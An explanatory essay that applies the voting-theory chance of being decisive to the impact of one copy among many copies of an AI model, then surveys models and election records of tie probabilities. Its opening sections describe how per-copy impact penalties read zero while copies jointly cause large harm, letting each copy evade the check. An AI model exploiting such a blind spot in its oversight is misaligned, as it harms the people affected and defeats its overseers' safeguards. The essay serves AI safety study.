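# The chance of being decisive as a measure of one AI copy's expected impact

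## Why one copy seems to make no difference when a million copies do

The chance of being decisive is the probability that a collective outcome depends on one agent's act. The idea comes from the study of voting. A single ballot almost never settles a national election, yet many people vote to influence the result, and political scientists, economists and philosophers have tried to work out whether that makes sense. One well-known answer is to estimate the probability that a single vote will make or break a tie, then multiply it by the value of the result to everyone it affects. The same calculation is relevant to AI safety, because companies now run enormous numbers of copies of a single AI model. One proposal for keeping AI systems safe is to penalise a system for changing the world too much. If the copies cause some harm only jointly, this penalty may be zero for each copy.

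A copy is one running instance of an AI model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers produced by training, which a company can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. A single machine often handles many conversations at once, so it is better to count copies by conversation or task than by hardware. Copies share the same weights but work in different circumstances. One might help a student with algebra while another drafts a letter to a landlord. Even so, a flaw in the weights can lead many copies to make the same mistake, just as a recipe that calls for too much salt affects the dinners of many people who cook from it.

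The number of copies is already large. In October 2026 OpenAI began moving everyone on ChatGPT's free and Go plans to a single model, GPT-6 Luna (News Wire, *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand*, 2026). In December the company put ChatGPT's audience at about 1.2 billion people a week, with more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). That leaves roughly 1.1 billion people a week whose questions go, by default, to one model. This figure counts people over a week, so it overstates how many copies run at any one moment. Most of the conversations also produce only text. But OpenAI now sells its paying users an agent, Dots, that keeps working on its own, and its jobs include monitoring household expenses (Faisal, 2026).

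### Impact and thresholds

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if an agent acts and what would have happened if it had not, with everyone else behaving exactly as before. Somebody who turns off a running tap in an empty house gets full credit for preventing a flood. If the water company had already cut off the supply, turning off the tap would have made no difference. The same action can therefore have a different impact depending on the circumstances, including what other people have done.

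Many effects simply add up: every extra car on a road puts a little more exhaust into the air. A threshold outcome behaves differently. It occurs if and only if at least a certain number of agents act in a certain way. A coach company might run a day trip to the coast only if twenty people book. With thirty bookings, one passenger can cancel and the coach still leaves. With twelve, one more booking does not save the trip. When exactly twenty people have booked, however, a single cancellation keeps the coach in the depot, and that is true of each of the twenty. An act is decisive if the collective outcome would have been different without it. (Voting theorists also call such an act pivotal.)

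Suppose that one million copies of a single model each manage one customer's account at the same bank. A copy earns its customer $50 by withdrawing the money today, perhaps because a rival bank is paying a joining bonus. If at least 500,000 copies withdraw, the bank fails and each of the town's one million residents loses $1,000, for a total loss of $1 billion.

The case is invented and simplified. In a real bank run, people at the front of the queue get their money and those at the back may not, so each depositor has a private reason to hurry. Here the failure costs every resident the same $1,000 (for example, through lost jobs and closed shops), no matter what their own copy did, and the only private advantage in withdrawing is the $50.

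Let 700,000 copies withdraw. The bank fails. Take any one of the 700,000 and imagine that it had left the money where it was, while the other 699,999 did just what they did. That is still 199,999 more than the bank's failure requires, so the bank fails anyway and the town loses the same $1 billion. To put it in symbols, write L(k) for the town's loss when k copies withdraw: $1 billion if k is 500,000 or more, and nothing otherwise. If n other copies withdraw, then one copy's counterfactual impact on the town is

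L(n + 1) − L(n).

With n = 699,999, this is $1 billion minus $1 billion, or zero, for each of the 700,000 copies that withdrew. It is also zero for the 300,000 that did not, since one more withdrawal from a failed bank would have added nothing to the loss. The million individual impacts therefore add up to zero, although together the copies cost the town $1 billion in exchange for $35 million in gains. To save the bank, 200,001 of the copies that withdrew would all have had to hold back.

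The subtraction itself is sound. It is a correct account of what one copy could have changed, and the mistake lies in reading a million such results as an account of the million. For that one needs a different comparison. Had none of the copies withdrawn, the bank would have stood, so all of them together made a difference of $1 billion. This is the model's policy-level impact: the difference made if all its copies behaved otherwise, rather than only one. ("Policy" is the machine-learning word for the rule by which an agent picks its actions.)

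Two systems are enough to produce the same pattern. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes two systems that normally divide a task between them, each ready to take over all of it if the other fails to perform. Each can work out that if it did nothing, almost exactly the same things would get done, so each puts its own impact near zero even though the pair has a very large one. The entry credits the observation to Stuart Armstrong, an early researcher on low-impact AI. The reason for the near-zero estimate is slightly different from the one in the bank example, where there is a surplus of withdrawals and no copy needs to react to any other. Arbital's pair has no surplus, so the estimate depends on the second system taking over if the first one stops.

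### Penalties for changing the world

These zeros matter because people have proposed building them into the goals of AI systems. The proposal grew out of the problem of side effects, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates with a robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. Since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list everything. The designer might instead penalise change in general and leave the robot to find a way of moving the box that disturbs little else.

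An impact penalty does this by subtraction. In the notation of Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the agent maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is the reward for the task, R measures how much the agent changes the world, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is a weight that sets how heavily change counts against the task. A deposit on a rented flat works in roughly this way. The tenant can live there much as they like, and pays at the end for whatever is different.

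This kind of penalty is attractive because it might make even crude goals safe. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a very powerful system could meet the goal of filtering the spam from one account by shutting down the internet. The penalty is meant to make that plan score badly, so they cap u but not R, which means no amount of filtered spam can outweigh an unlimited amount of disruption. Choosing the penalty's weight, μ, is still difficult. If μ is very large, the agent does nothing, and designers who lower it step by step may go straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour, with no useful range in between.

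R measures change from a baseline, the imagined course of events with which the penalty compares the actual one. A household that wants to know how much its new boiler saves can compare this winter's gas bill with last winter's, or with what the old boiler would have cost to run this winter. The second comparison is better because last winter may have been milder, but the household has to estimate what the old boiler would have cost.

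Designers of impact penalties face much the same choice. Amodei and colleagues describe a naive option, which is to penalize distance from the world's initial state. This gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including natural changes and those made by other agents. A more careful option is to compare the future under the agent's behaviour with the future in which it stays passive, such as a robot standing in place. But it isn't always clear what should count as passive, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. The proposal on Arbital also uses inaction as its baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare against a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on.

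Consider what happens when a developer applies either of the last two baselines to one copy at a time. Give each of the 700,000 withdrawing copies its own penalty, and for simplicity let R be the change in the town's losses, in dollars. The task reward is 50. With this one copy idle, or never switched on, the bank would have failed anyway, so R is zero and

U = 50 − μ × 0 = 50.

Raising μ to a thousand or a million leaves the result at 50. Every copy withdraws, and each has a measured impact of zero. Armstrong and Levinstein warn near the end of their paper that a series of low-impact AIs may have a large impact together. But they wrote their definition for a single AI, where it is clear what the baseline leaves switched off. With a million copies, it could be one copy or all of them. The measured impact is zero if "the AI" means one copy, and the whole billion dollars if it means the model.

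### The voter's answer

The zero also depends on the final count, which no copy knows when it acts. A copy that must decide in the morning does not know that 700,000 withdrawals will have gone through by evening, and can at best estimate the number. Similarly, a voter on election day cannot rule out a tie, though she may later learn that her candidate won by 40,000 votes and conclude that she might as well have stayed at home.

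The voter's answer is to judge the act by what she could know in advance:

expected impact = p × S.

Here p is the chance of being decisive, the probability that everyone else's votes leave hers to decide the result. S is the stakes, the total difference in value between the two results for everyone affected. People reason like this about smoke alarms. An alarm will probably never detect a fire, but it is worth buying because so much depends on it if there is one. Likewise, a vote that will probably change nothing can be worth casting if S is large enough to make up for the small p.

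For a copy at the bank, S is $1 billion, and p is the probability that exactly 499,999 of the other 999,999 copies withdraw. If fewer withdraw, the bank survives even if this copy withdraws too, and if more do, the bank fails whatever this copy does. If exactly 499,999 withdraw, this copy's withdrawal earns one customer $50 but makes the bank fail, which costs the town $1 billion.

An example in Armstrong and Levinstein seems at first to be a reason not to count such cases. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter ate apricots instead of biscuits, he chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. In hindsight, the breakfast decided the election. They hold that it should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor things could have swung such a close election, so they look for measures of what an observer could have predicted beforehand.

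The voter also judges beforehand, but unlike the cook, she knows which candidate her action would help. As far as anyone could tell in advance, the apricots were as likely to help Bob as Alice, so the possible effects roughly cancel and the expected difference is close to zero. A vote for Alice can only help Alice. Likewise, in the example, a withdrawal can only push the bank towards failure, so its small chance of causing the failure is not offset by an equal chance of preventing it.

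A developer could therefore replace R, which was zero for all 700,000 copies, with p × S in each copy's penalty. The new penalty is above zero whenever the copy sees any chance of being exactly at the threshold. Its size depends on what the copy has reason to expect the others to do. If the copy is almost certain that about 700,000 will withdraw, it has almost no chance of being decisive, so the penalty is close to zero. If it has little idea whether the total will be 300,000 or 700,000, being decisive is a real possibility, and the penalty is larger. Whether this penalty would keep the money in the bank depends on how small p is when a million others are also choosing.

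## Mathematical models of the chance of casting a decisive vote

In an election between two candidates, Alice and Bob, a voter's p is the chance that the other voters tie. The copies at the bank are in nearly the same position, because 499,999 withdrawals out of 999,999 are as close to an even split as an odd number allows. Calculating p requires an assumption about how the others choose. Depending on the assumption, the models in the literature give values from about 1 in 1,250 down to 1 in 10⁹⁰ for an electorate of a million.

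Let n be the number of other voters, assumed to be even, and let p be the chance that they tie. This p measures the full effect of voting for Alice rather than for Bob. Some authors, including the economist Dan Usher (2011) in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, halve it because a voter who stays at home leaves the tie to a coin toss, which gives Alice an even chance. If n is odd, one vote can only make or prevent a tie, which is worth half as much as deciding the election. But either candidate can be one vote ahead, so the expected effect is about the same, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Casting the Decisive Vote*.

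### Independent votes

Suppose that every other voter chooses Alice with the same known probability q, independently of everyone else, like a row of people tossing identical weighted coins. Any particular sequence of votes that contains n/2 for each candidate has probability q^(n/2) × (1 − q)^(n/2). The number of such sequences is n! / ((n/2)!)², where n! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n. The chance of a tie is the product:

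p = [n! / ((n/2)!)²] × q^(n/2) × (1 − q)^(n/2).

With two other voters and fair coins this gives one half, since two of the four possible sequences are ties. For a million voters the factorials are unmanageable, so Usher replaces them with Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)^n. The top of the fraction becomes √(2πn) × (n/e)^n, and the bottom becomes πn × (n/2e)^n. Most of this cancels and leaves 2^n × √(2/(πn)). Since 2^n is the same as 4^(n/2), the formula tidies up to

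p ≈ √(2/(πn)) × (4q(1 − q))^(n/2).

The approximation is close even for a small committee. If each of the eight other voters decides by a fair coin flip, the exact chance of a tie is 0.273, and the formula gives 0.282.

If q is exactly one half, then 4q(1 − q) is 1, the second factor disappears, and p is about 0.8/√n. For a million voters, that is about 0.0008. Under this square-root law, an electorate four times as large halves a voter's chance of being decisive. The law goes back to the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, whose 1946 paper gave the first definition of voting power that ignores how people are actually likely to vote. As *LS Penrose's limit theorem* explains, the definition assumes that all the other voters choose independently and are equally likely to say yes or no. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the same measure in 1965.

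The chance p falls sharply when q moves slightly away from one half. At q = 0.505, 4q(1 − q) is 0.9999, and the formula raises it to the power of 500,000. The result is about e⁻⁵⁰, which lowers p to roughly 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵. At q = 0.51, the factor is about e⁻²⁰⁰ and p is roughly 10⁻⁹⁰, as Beck (1975) computed in *A note on the probability of a tied election*. In *To vote or not to vote*, Owen and Grofman (1984) derived the simple approximation e^(−2n(q − ½)²) for the second factor, so doubling the distance from one half quadruples the exponent.

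The chance is so small because independent choices cancel out. When a million people each vote for Alice with probability 0.51, her expected total is 510,000, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that total, is only 500 votes. A tie would be 20 standard deviations away. Usher remarks that the world's entire national income would not be enough to compensate anyone for so small a chance of casting the decisive vote.

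The same cancelling makes the fair-coin model overstate the chance of casting a decisive vote. Gelman and Katz (2001, *How much does a vote count?*) calculate that a million fair coins produce a gap between the candidates with a standard deviation of 1,000 votes. Under that model, about two thirds of million-voter elections would finish with a gap of less than 1,000, but very few real ones do.

### Votes with an unknown share

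A voter who reads the polls does not know q. She may think that Alice will get about 52%, and that the polls could easily be wrong by a few points. A probability density f over Alice's share of the vote is a natural way to represent this uncertainty. The area under f over a range of shares is the probability that Alice's share falls in that range. For example, if her share is equally likely to be anything from 48% to 52%, and cannot fall outside that range, then f is 25 within it, because the total area must be 1 and 25 × 0.04 = 1.

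I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer in 1975, and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981), in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*, calculated p for a voter who is uncertain about q. In the simplest case, the voter has no idea what q is, and treats it as equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each possible total for Alice, from 0 to n, then has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). This can be shown with n + 1 points scattered at random along a ruler that runs from 0 to 1. One point marks the value of q, and each of the other n points counts as a vote for Alice if it lands to the left of that point, which happens with probability q. Alice's total is the number of points to the left of the point marking q. Since all the points are placed in the same way, the point marking q is equally likely to be the leftmost, the second from the left, or in any other position. A tie is therefore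 one of n + 1 equally likely totals, and p = 1/(n + 1).

Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, derive the result by integration. They write it as 1/N because their N includes the voter herself. If a copy at the bank has no idea how many of the 999,999 others will withdraw, this formula gives a p of exactly 1 in a million.

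Other densities need one more step. For any given q, the chance of a tie is the formula for independent votes. Plotted against q, this chance makes a very narrow bell shape around one half. With a million voters the bell is 0.0008 high and about 0.00125 wide, an eighth of a percentage point. (Width here means the area under the bell divided by its height.) The voter's uncertainty covers several percentage points, so f hardly changes across such a narrow window. The probability that q falls inside it is about f(½) × 0.00125, and if q does, the chance of a tie is about 0.0008. In general the height is √(2/(πn)) and the width is √(π/(2n)), which multiply to exactly 1/n. Hence

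p ≈ f(½)/n.

This is the 1/n law. An electorate four times as large cuts the chance to a quarter, and everything the voter knows about the candidates enters through one number, the height of her density at an even split. An example comes from Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*: a forecast of 52% for one party with a standard error of 3 points. If the forecast errors follow a normal curve, f(½) is about 10.6, and p is about 10.6/n. (The article prints 1.84/n, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

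| What the voter believes about the others | Chance of a tie among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Each independently chooses Alice with probability 50% | about 8 in 10,000 |
| Each independently chooses Alice with probability 50.5% | about 1.5 in 10²⁵ |
| Each independently chooses Alice with probability 51% | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |
| Alice's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
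| Alice's share is equally likely to be anything from 48% to 52% | about 1 in 40,000 |
| Alice's forecast share is 52%, with a standard error of 3 points | about 1 in 94,000 |

### Why a little uncertainty changes so much

If a voter is 99% sure that q is 0.51 and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that it is exactly 0.5, her chance of being decisive is about 1% of 8 in 10,000, or 8 in a million. If she were certain that q was 0.51, it would be about 10⁻⁹⁰. Nearly all of her chance comes from the small probability that the race is even, because the other case adds almost nothing to the average. Treating q as uncertain also removes an oddity of the model with a known q, where a half-point change in support can make a realistic chance of being decisive practically zero. Le Breton and colleagues report that Chamberlain and Rothschild preferred the unknown share partly because its predictions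 have no such jump near a tie.

The difference is hard to notice because it doesn't show up in any single voter. Each person has an even chance of choosing Alice whether votes are fair coin flips or her share of support is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. But the chance that two people both choose her is one quarter with fair coins and one third with the unknown share. Votes are correlated when the share is unknown, because learning that one stranger supports Alice is some evidence that she is popular.

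Usher gives an example with the opposite result. Exactly a million people vote, and exactly half are known to support the left party. A voter picked at random is still as likely to support the left as the right, yet a tie is certain. Even odds for each voter are therefore compatible with a p of 1, 8 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

Some kinds of correlation matter less. Le Breton and colleagues divide the population into groups whose members' votes are correlated with one another but not with anybody else's. In a country made up entirely of couples, p is about 0.69/√n, compared with 0.80/√n without correlation. The square-root law holds whenever the groups have a fixed maximum size, as families or small workplaces do. The 1/n law replaces it when the number of groups is fixed and the groups grow with the population, as regions do.

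Penrose found evidence of such large-scale correlation. If votes were fair and independent coin tosses, the square of the winning margin, divided by the number of voters, would average 1 over many elections. In a 1952 monograph, he checked twenty-six American presidential elections, found an average far above 1, and concluded that people vote in blocs.

Gelman and colleagues attribute the correlation to swings of opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and adding more voters does not average out the shift. In 2000 California had thirty-eight times as many voters as Vermont. If California behaved like thirty-eight independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but forecasters are about as unsure of large states as of small ones. To test the explanation, Gelman and colleagues took presidential votes by congressional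 district, shifted each year's national result to 50%, and shuffled the districts at random among the states. This removed the national, regional and state swings, and the square-root law then fitted almost perfectly.

The choice of law affects which voting weights seem fair. A US presidential candidate who wins a state normally gets all its votes in the Electoral College, and big states have more of them. Suppose that a state's chance of tipping the national result is proportional to its population. Under the square-root law, a voter's influence then grows with the size of her state, so Banzhaf claimed that the system favours people in large states. Penrose's followers have recommended weights proportional to the square root of the population instead, including for countries in the European Union's Council of Ministers. Under the 1/n law, the two effects of size cancel, and Gelman and colleagues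 conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair.

### Brennan's calculation

The best-known argument that voting is futile assumes that q is known. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan imagines a candidate whose victory is worth $33 billion to the common good. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the US presidential election of 2004, and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting her. The formula for independent votes gives a chance of a tie of about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶⁶⁰. Multiplying that by $33 billion gives a vote for her an expected value of $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which Brennan notes is 2,648 orders of magnitude less than a penny.

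The arithmetic is correct, but the philosopher Zach Barnett (2020) argues in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that the 50.5% figure is the problem. If each voter's chance of supporting the candidate is 50% instead, the value of a vote rises to over a million dollars. Polls cannot distinguish those two cases, so anyone whose argument depends on the difference needs a very good reason for choosing one of them.

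Barnett then considers what else the model implies. Under Brennan's assumptions, if a candidate has 50.5% support, the probability that her opponent wins or ties is less than 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, roughly that of a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Yet with so small a lead, her opponent should have a reasonable chance. With 122 million independent voters, the standard deviation of the leader's share is under 0.005 percentage points, so the share is practically certain to land between 50.4% and 50.6%, a precision no election forecast can achieve.

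Ord argues more directly that Brennan begs the question. By fixing q at 50.5% with so many voters, Brennan in effect assumes a close election that is not a tie, and then finds that a tie is very unlikely. If q is instead equally likely to take any value between 40% and 60%, f(½) is 5 and p is 5/n, or about 1 in 24 million, which is enough to undo Brennan's result. Brennan's model also conflicts with the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where 2,461,708 people voted and control of the upper house came down to a single vote in one district. If the model is right, such an event should not happen in the lifetime of the universe.

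Voting is not always worthwhile. When the winner is a foregone conclusion, the chance p of casting the decisive vote can be far below 1/n, where n is the number of voters. But a close race does not imply that p is astronomically small.

### A lower bound from the underdog's chances

A voter who distrusts every proposed density can still use Ord's lower bound for p, which requires only n and the underdog's chance of winning, w. Its one substantial assumption is that the probability distribution over Alice's possible totals has a single peak, meaning that as the total increases from 0 to n, the probabilities never fall before the peak and never rise after it.

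In the proof, a tie is the middle total, n/2. Bob wins at the n/2 possible totals below it, and Alice wins at the n/2 above it. The peak cannot be on both sides, so at least one side does not contain it. On that side, the probabilities never fall from the far end towards the middle.

Together, the probabilities on that side make up one candidate's chance of winning. Whichever candidate it is, the chance is at least w, because the underdog is by definition the one with the smaller chance. It is spread over n/2 totals, so on average each has a probability of at least w ÷ (n/2), or 2w/n. The total next to the tie is the likeliest on its side, and so is at least equal to the average. The tie is one step closer to the peak, or is the peak, and is at least as likely again. Therefore

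p ≥ 2w/n.

If there are ten other voters and the underdog has a 20% chance, the five totals on the side without the peak share at least 20%, an average of at least 4% each, so a tie must have a probability of at least 4%. In a large election, the bound is about 1/n if both candidates have about an even chance, 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1% chance. No better bound is possible from these assumptions alone, because the probability of a tie equals the bound when all totals are equally likely.

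The independent-votes model also has a single peak, so the bound applies to Brennan's example. It can be rearranged as w ≤ np/2, where w is the underdog's chance of winning. Brennan's p of 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶⁶⁰ and his 122 million voters therefore imply that this chance is at most about 9 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, which is Barnett's absurd figure again.

Barnett, who arrived at a similar argument independently, gets a bound five times as high by also assuming that when the favourite fails to win a majority, she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent at least half the time. At least half of w then falls on the totals that give her between 45% and 50% of the vote. There are about n/20 of those totals, so p is at least (w/2) ÷ (n/20), or 10w/n. He supports the assumption with US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, in which eleven of twelve upsets were that close. The stronger bound helps him defend voting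 as a way of doing good, but Ord prefers to assume less.

### Supermajorities, constituencies and recounts

Ord's proof also works for votes that need more than a simple majority. If a proposal needs a share m of the votes, the decisive total is no longer in the middle, and the side without the peak may contain more of the possible totals. In that worst case, the probability w is spread over about nm totals, which gives p ≥ w/(nm). When m is one half, this is the original bound. For a two-thirds majority with even chances of success, the bound is 0.75/n.

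Many countries elect a government in two stages: voters choose a representative for each constituency, and the representatives choose a leader. If the constituencies have equal weight, the bound applies at each stage. Suppose a constituency has n₁ voters and the local underdog has a 25% chance of winning. Each voter there has at least a 1/(2n₁) chance of deciding who represents it. Suppose also that there are n₂ constituencies and that, given a tie in this one, the national underdog has a 10% chance of winning most of them. The constituency then has at least a 1/(5n₂) chance of deciding the national result, so each of its voters has at least a 1/(10n₁n₂) chance of doing so. With a hundred constituencies of 10,000 voters each, this lower bound is 1 in 10 million.

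Using a worst case twice probably makes the estimate lower than it needs to be. The US Electoral College needs its own model because states have different weights.

Gelman and Katz show that p hardly changes if a tie, or anything near one, would lead to recounts and lawsuits. This answers the objection that, because of such disputes, no single vote ever decides a large election. Suppose that disputes make the result uncertain whenever the gap is small, so that Alice's chance of being declared the winner climbs gradually from 0 to 1 as her total passes through a range of 1,000 votes. One more vote in that range raises her chance by only about a thousandth. But the election is about a thousand times as likely to land somewhere in the range as on one exact total, so the expected effect of a vote is the same. The argument requires only that the disputed range be narrow compared with the uncertainty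 about the result.

### When the bound fails

The proof uses the single peak only to show that one side of the tie has no peak on it. Several peaks do no harm if they are all on the same side. The bound can fail when there is a peak on each side and almost nothing between them. Barnett describes a voter who sees two polls, one giving Daisy 55% and the other 45%, and suspects that exactly one is a fraud. She should expect a result near one of those figures, and not near 50%. (Identical copies of an AI model could produce the same pattern.)

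Even then, the bound sometimes still holds. Ord considers a voter who expects a landslide but cannot say for whom. The voter thinks there are two possible situations, each with a single peak and a 5% chance for the underdog. The chance of being decisive is at least 1/(10n) in each situation, and therefore overall. The bound fails if the voter believes that whichever poll is honest, the landslide it predicts is practically certain. The underdog's chance within each situation is then close to zero, even though the voter gives both candidates an even chance overall.

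The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the proof in a blog post, *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. A commenter called Daniel objected that a probability always depends on what somebody knows, so a mathematical proof that p is at least 1/n is "ludicrous". In Daniel's example, an intelligence analyst expects an even split in Florida but, the day before the election, decodes messages showing that foreign agents control the voting machines. The analyst's chance of being decisive drops from perhaps 1 in 10 million to zero, and no theorem can show that this is a mistake. Daniel added that a voter's density could also peak so sharply at 55% that p is as close to zero as one likes.

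The objection is right against a bound of 1/n for every election. Gelman agreed in his reply, writing that some 15 to 20 million Californians would vote in the coming presidential election and that any reasonable forecast made the chance of a tie there much less than 1 in 20 million. But Ord's bound is 2w/n, as another commenter, Carlos, pointed out. In California w is close to zero, so the bound is too. Both are also close to zero for a sharp peak at 55%.

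A person's knowledge therefore affects the bound through w. Ord presents the result as a consistency requirement between two probabilities of the same kind. Someone who believes that the underdog has a 10% chance of winning must also believe that her own vote has at least a 1/(5n) chance of being decisive, and a forecasting model must satisfy the same condition.

The hacked machines are a harder case because the analyst may not know which candidate the agents prefer. Then w could be one half while p is zero. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the votes determine the winner.

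## Estimates from election forecasts and records of close elections

No single ballot has ever settled an American presidential election, so counting past cases cannot give an estimate of p. Voters' own estimates would not help much either, because people are bad at judging probabilities close to zero. Statisticians instead count similar events that happen more often, which Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman call "precursor events" in *How to think about extremely unlikely events*. To estimate the chance of a tie in a large election, they would find the chance that the result is within 10,000 votes and divide it by 10,000. Road engineers similarly count near misses at a junction that has not yet had a fatal crash.

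The division assumes that a margin of 3 votes is about as likely as a margin of 3,000. Records of US House elections support this, at least for margins up to 1,000. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events that Have Never Occurred*, counted 20,597 House elections between 1900 and 1992. The margin was under 1,000 votes in 585 of them, under 500 in 293, under 100 in 49 and under 10 in 6. These counts come to between 0.49 and 0.6 elections per vote of margin. At that rate, about half an election in 20,597 should be decided by one vote, a chance of roughly 1 in 41,000 for a House race picked at random.

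The chance of being decisive is harder to estimate for presidential elections. There have been far fewer of them, each consists of fifty-one separate contests, and an average over many years leaves out what a voter knows about this year's race.

### The 1992 election

To decide a presidential election, a voter has to break a tie in her own state, and her state's electoral votes have to decide the national result. Gelman, King and Boscardin therefore multiplied two probabilities:

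p = P(her state is tied) × P(her state is decisive, given that it is tied).

Both came from a forecasting model, a formula that predicts the Democratic share of the vote in each state from facts available before the election. These include national polls from two months earlier, the president's approval rating, economic growth, and how the state voted in the last two elections. The researchers fitted the formula to the elections from 1948 to 1988 and used the same elections to estimate its typical error, which was about 2.5 percentage points for the whole country, another 2.5 for each region (5 in the South), and 3.5 for each state on its own.

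The size of these errors matters as much as the forecast itself. If a state's forecast is 51%, a tie is more likely when the typical error is 2 points than when it is 10, because a larger error spreads the probability over more results. The researchers applied the 1/n law, p ≈ f(½)/n, to each state's forecast to estimate the first factor.

The second factor is easy to get wrong because a tie in one state is evidence about the results in others. Utah is strongly Republican, so if its vote were tied, the Democrats would almost certainly be doing far better than expected elsewhere too, and would win the presidency without Utah. To allow for this, the researchers added the imagined tie to their data, fitted the model again, and simulated the other forty-nine states 1,250 times. They then estimated how often neither party would have a majority without the tied state. Since 1,250 simulations are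 too few to measure very small chances directly, they based this estimate on a smooth curve fitted to the simulated totals.

In the 1992 presidential election, the estimated chance that one vote would be decisive was about 1 in 10 million in most states. It was highest in some small, politically moderate states, such as Vermont at 1 in 3.5 million, and lower in Utah and Nebraska. The national popular vote alone gives a similar figure. The model forecast 51.5% for the Democrats with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so the probability density at an even split was about 6.9. Dividing that by 92 million voters gives a chance of about 1 in 13 million of an exact national tie.

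The same method gave about 1 in 10 million for six of the nine earlier elections the researchers examined, and as high as 1 in 1.5 million for Nevada in 1960 and Alaska in 1976. In the landslide years of 1964, 1972 and 1984, the chance was on the order of 1 in hundreds of millions everywhere. The researchers trusted the landslide figures less because they depend on the far ends of the forecast curve, where there is little data to check it.

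A rougher calculation uses past results instead of a forecasting model. In the elections from 1948 to 1988, 18% of state results fell between 48% and 52%, and a shift of 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner in two of the eleven elections. For a state with 2 million voters and 10 electoral votes, the chance of one vote being decisive is then about 1 in 25 million. This is lower than the 1992 estimate, as expected, because the average includes landslides.

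### The elections of 2008, 2016 and 2020

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used a forecast of 10,000 simulated elections based on polls from late October 2008, with some of the error shared across the country. They multiplied the two factors in the opposite order, which doesn't change the product. The first factor was the chance that a state's electoral votes are needed to win, and the second was the chance that the state is tied if its votes are needed.

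States that rank high on one factor often rank low on the other. California's 55 electoral votes had an 18% chance of being needed, but if they were needed, the chance of a tie among its millions of voters was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire's electoral votes had a less than 1% chance of being needed, but the chance of a tie if they were needed was 1 in 70,000. Multiplying the two factors gives a voter about a 1 in 560 million chance of being decisive in California and about a 1 in 10 million chance in New Hampshire, New Mexico, Virginia and Colorado. The average for everyone who voted was 1 in 60 million.

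For small groups of voters, the chance of being decisive grows in proportion to the group's size. There was a 1.2% chance that New Mexico's result would be needed to decide the national election. If it was needed, a thousand extra supporters would have had a 1.3% chance of changing it, which gives them an overall chance of about 1 in 6,000 of deciding the election.

The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the result in 39 of the 50 states, but this accuracy is little evidence about the far ends of the curve. To allow for surprises, the researchers used a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal one. This barely changed p in Ohio, from 3.4 to 3.1 in 100 million. In the District of Columbia, where the Democrats always win easily, it raised p from 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹², a difference of more than seventy orders of magnitude, even though both curves are reasonable assumptions.

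In 2016 Gelman published a map of the same probabilities, which Pierre-Antoine Kremp had calculated from his own forecast. The chance was 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and around 1 in a billion or less in the safest states. In Vermont, the chance had been among the highest in 1992 but was now close to zero. When a reader questioned whether anyone could estimate such small numbers, Gelman agreed that those near 1 in a billion were "speculative and model dependent". He thought the figures near 1 in a million were solid, because one can also reach them by counting the realistic outcomes in a state.

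The Economist included the chance of casting the decisive ballot in its 2020 forecast, which it built with Gelman and Merlin Heidemanns. That year the online magazine UnHerd quoted figures from Gelman's model: 1 in 7.7 million for Pennsylvania, about 1 in 12 million for Nevada, and 1 in 9.4 billion for California. Across all these elections, the estimates for the most competitive states stay between about 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, except in landslides. The estimates for safe states vary far more and are much less reliable.

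### Elections that turned on one vote

Smaller elections are sometimes decided by one vote, so the frequency of decisive votes can be counted directly. In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2003) counted votes cast for a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. They found one such vote in every 89,000 cast in elections to the US Congress, and one in every 15,000 in elections to state legislatures, which have smaller electorates.

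The congressional figure is about half the estimate based on near misses in House races. A gap of that size isn't surprising, because only six House elections in more than ninety years had a margin under ten votes, so a single tie more or less changes a direct count a great deal. Recounts may also contribute to the gap, since Mulligan and Hunter found that they affect how often one-vote margins occur.

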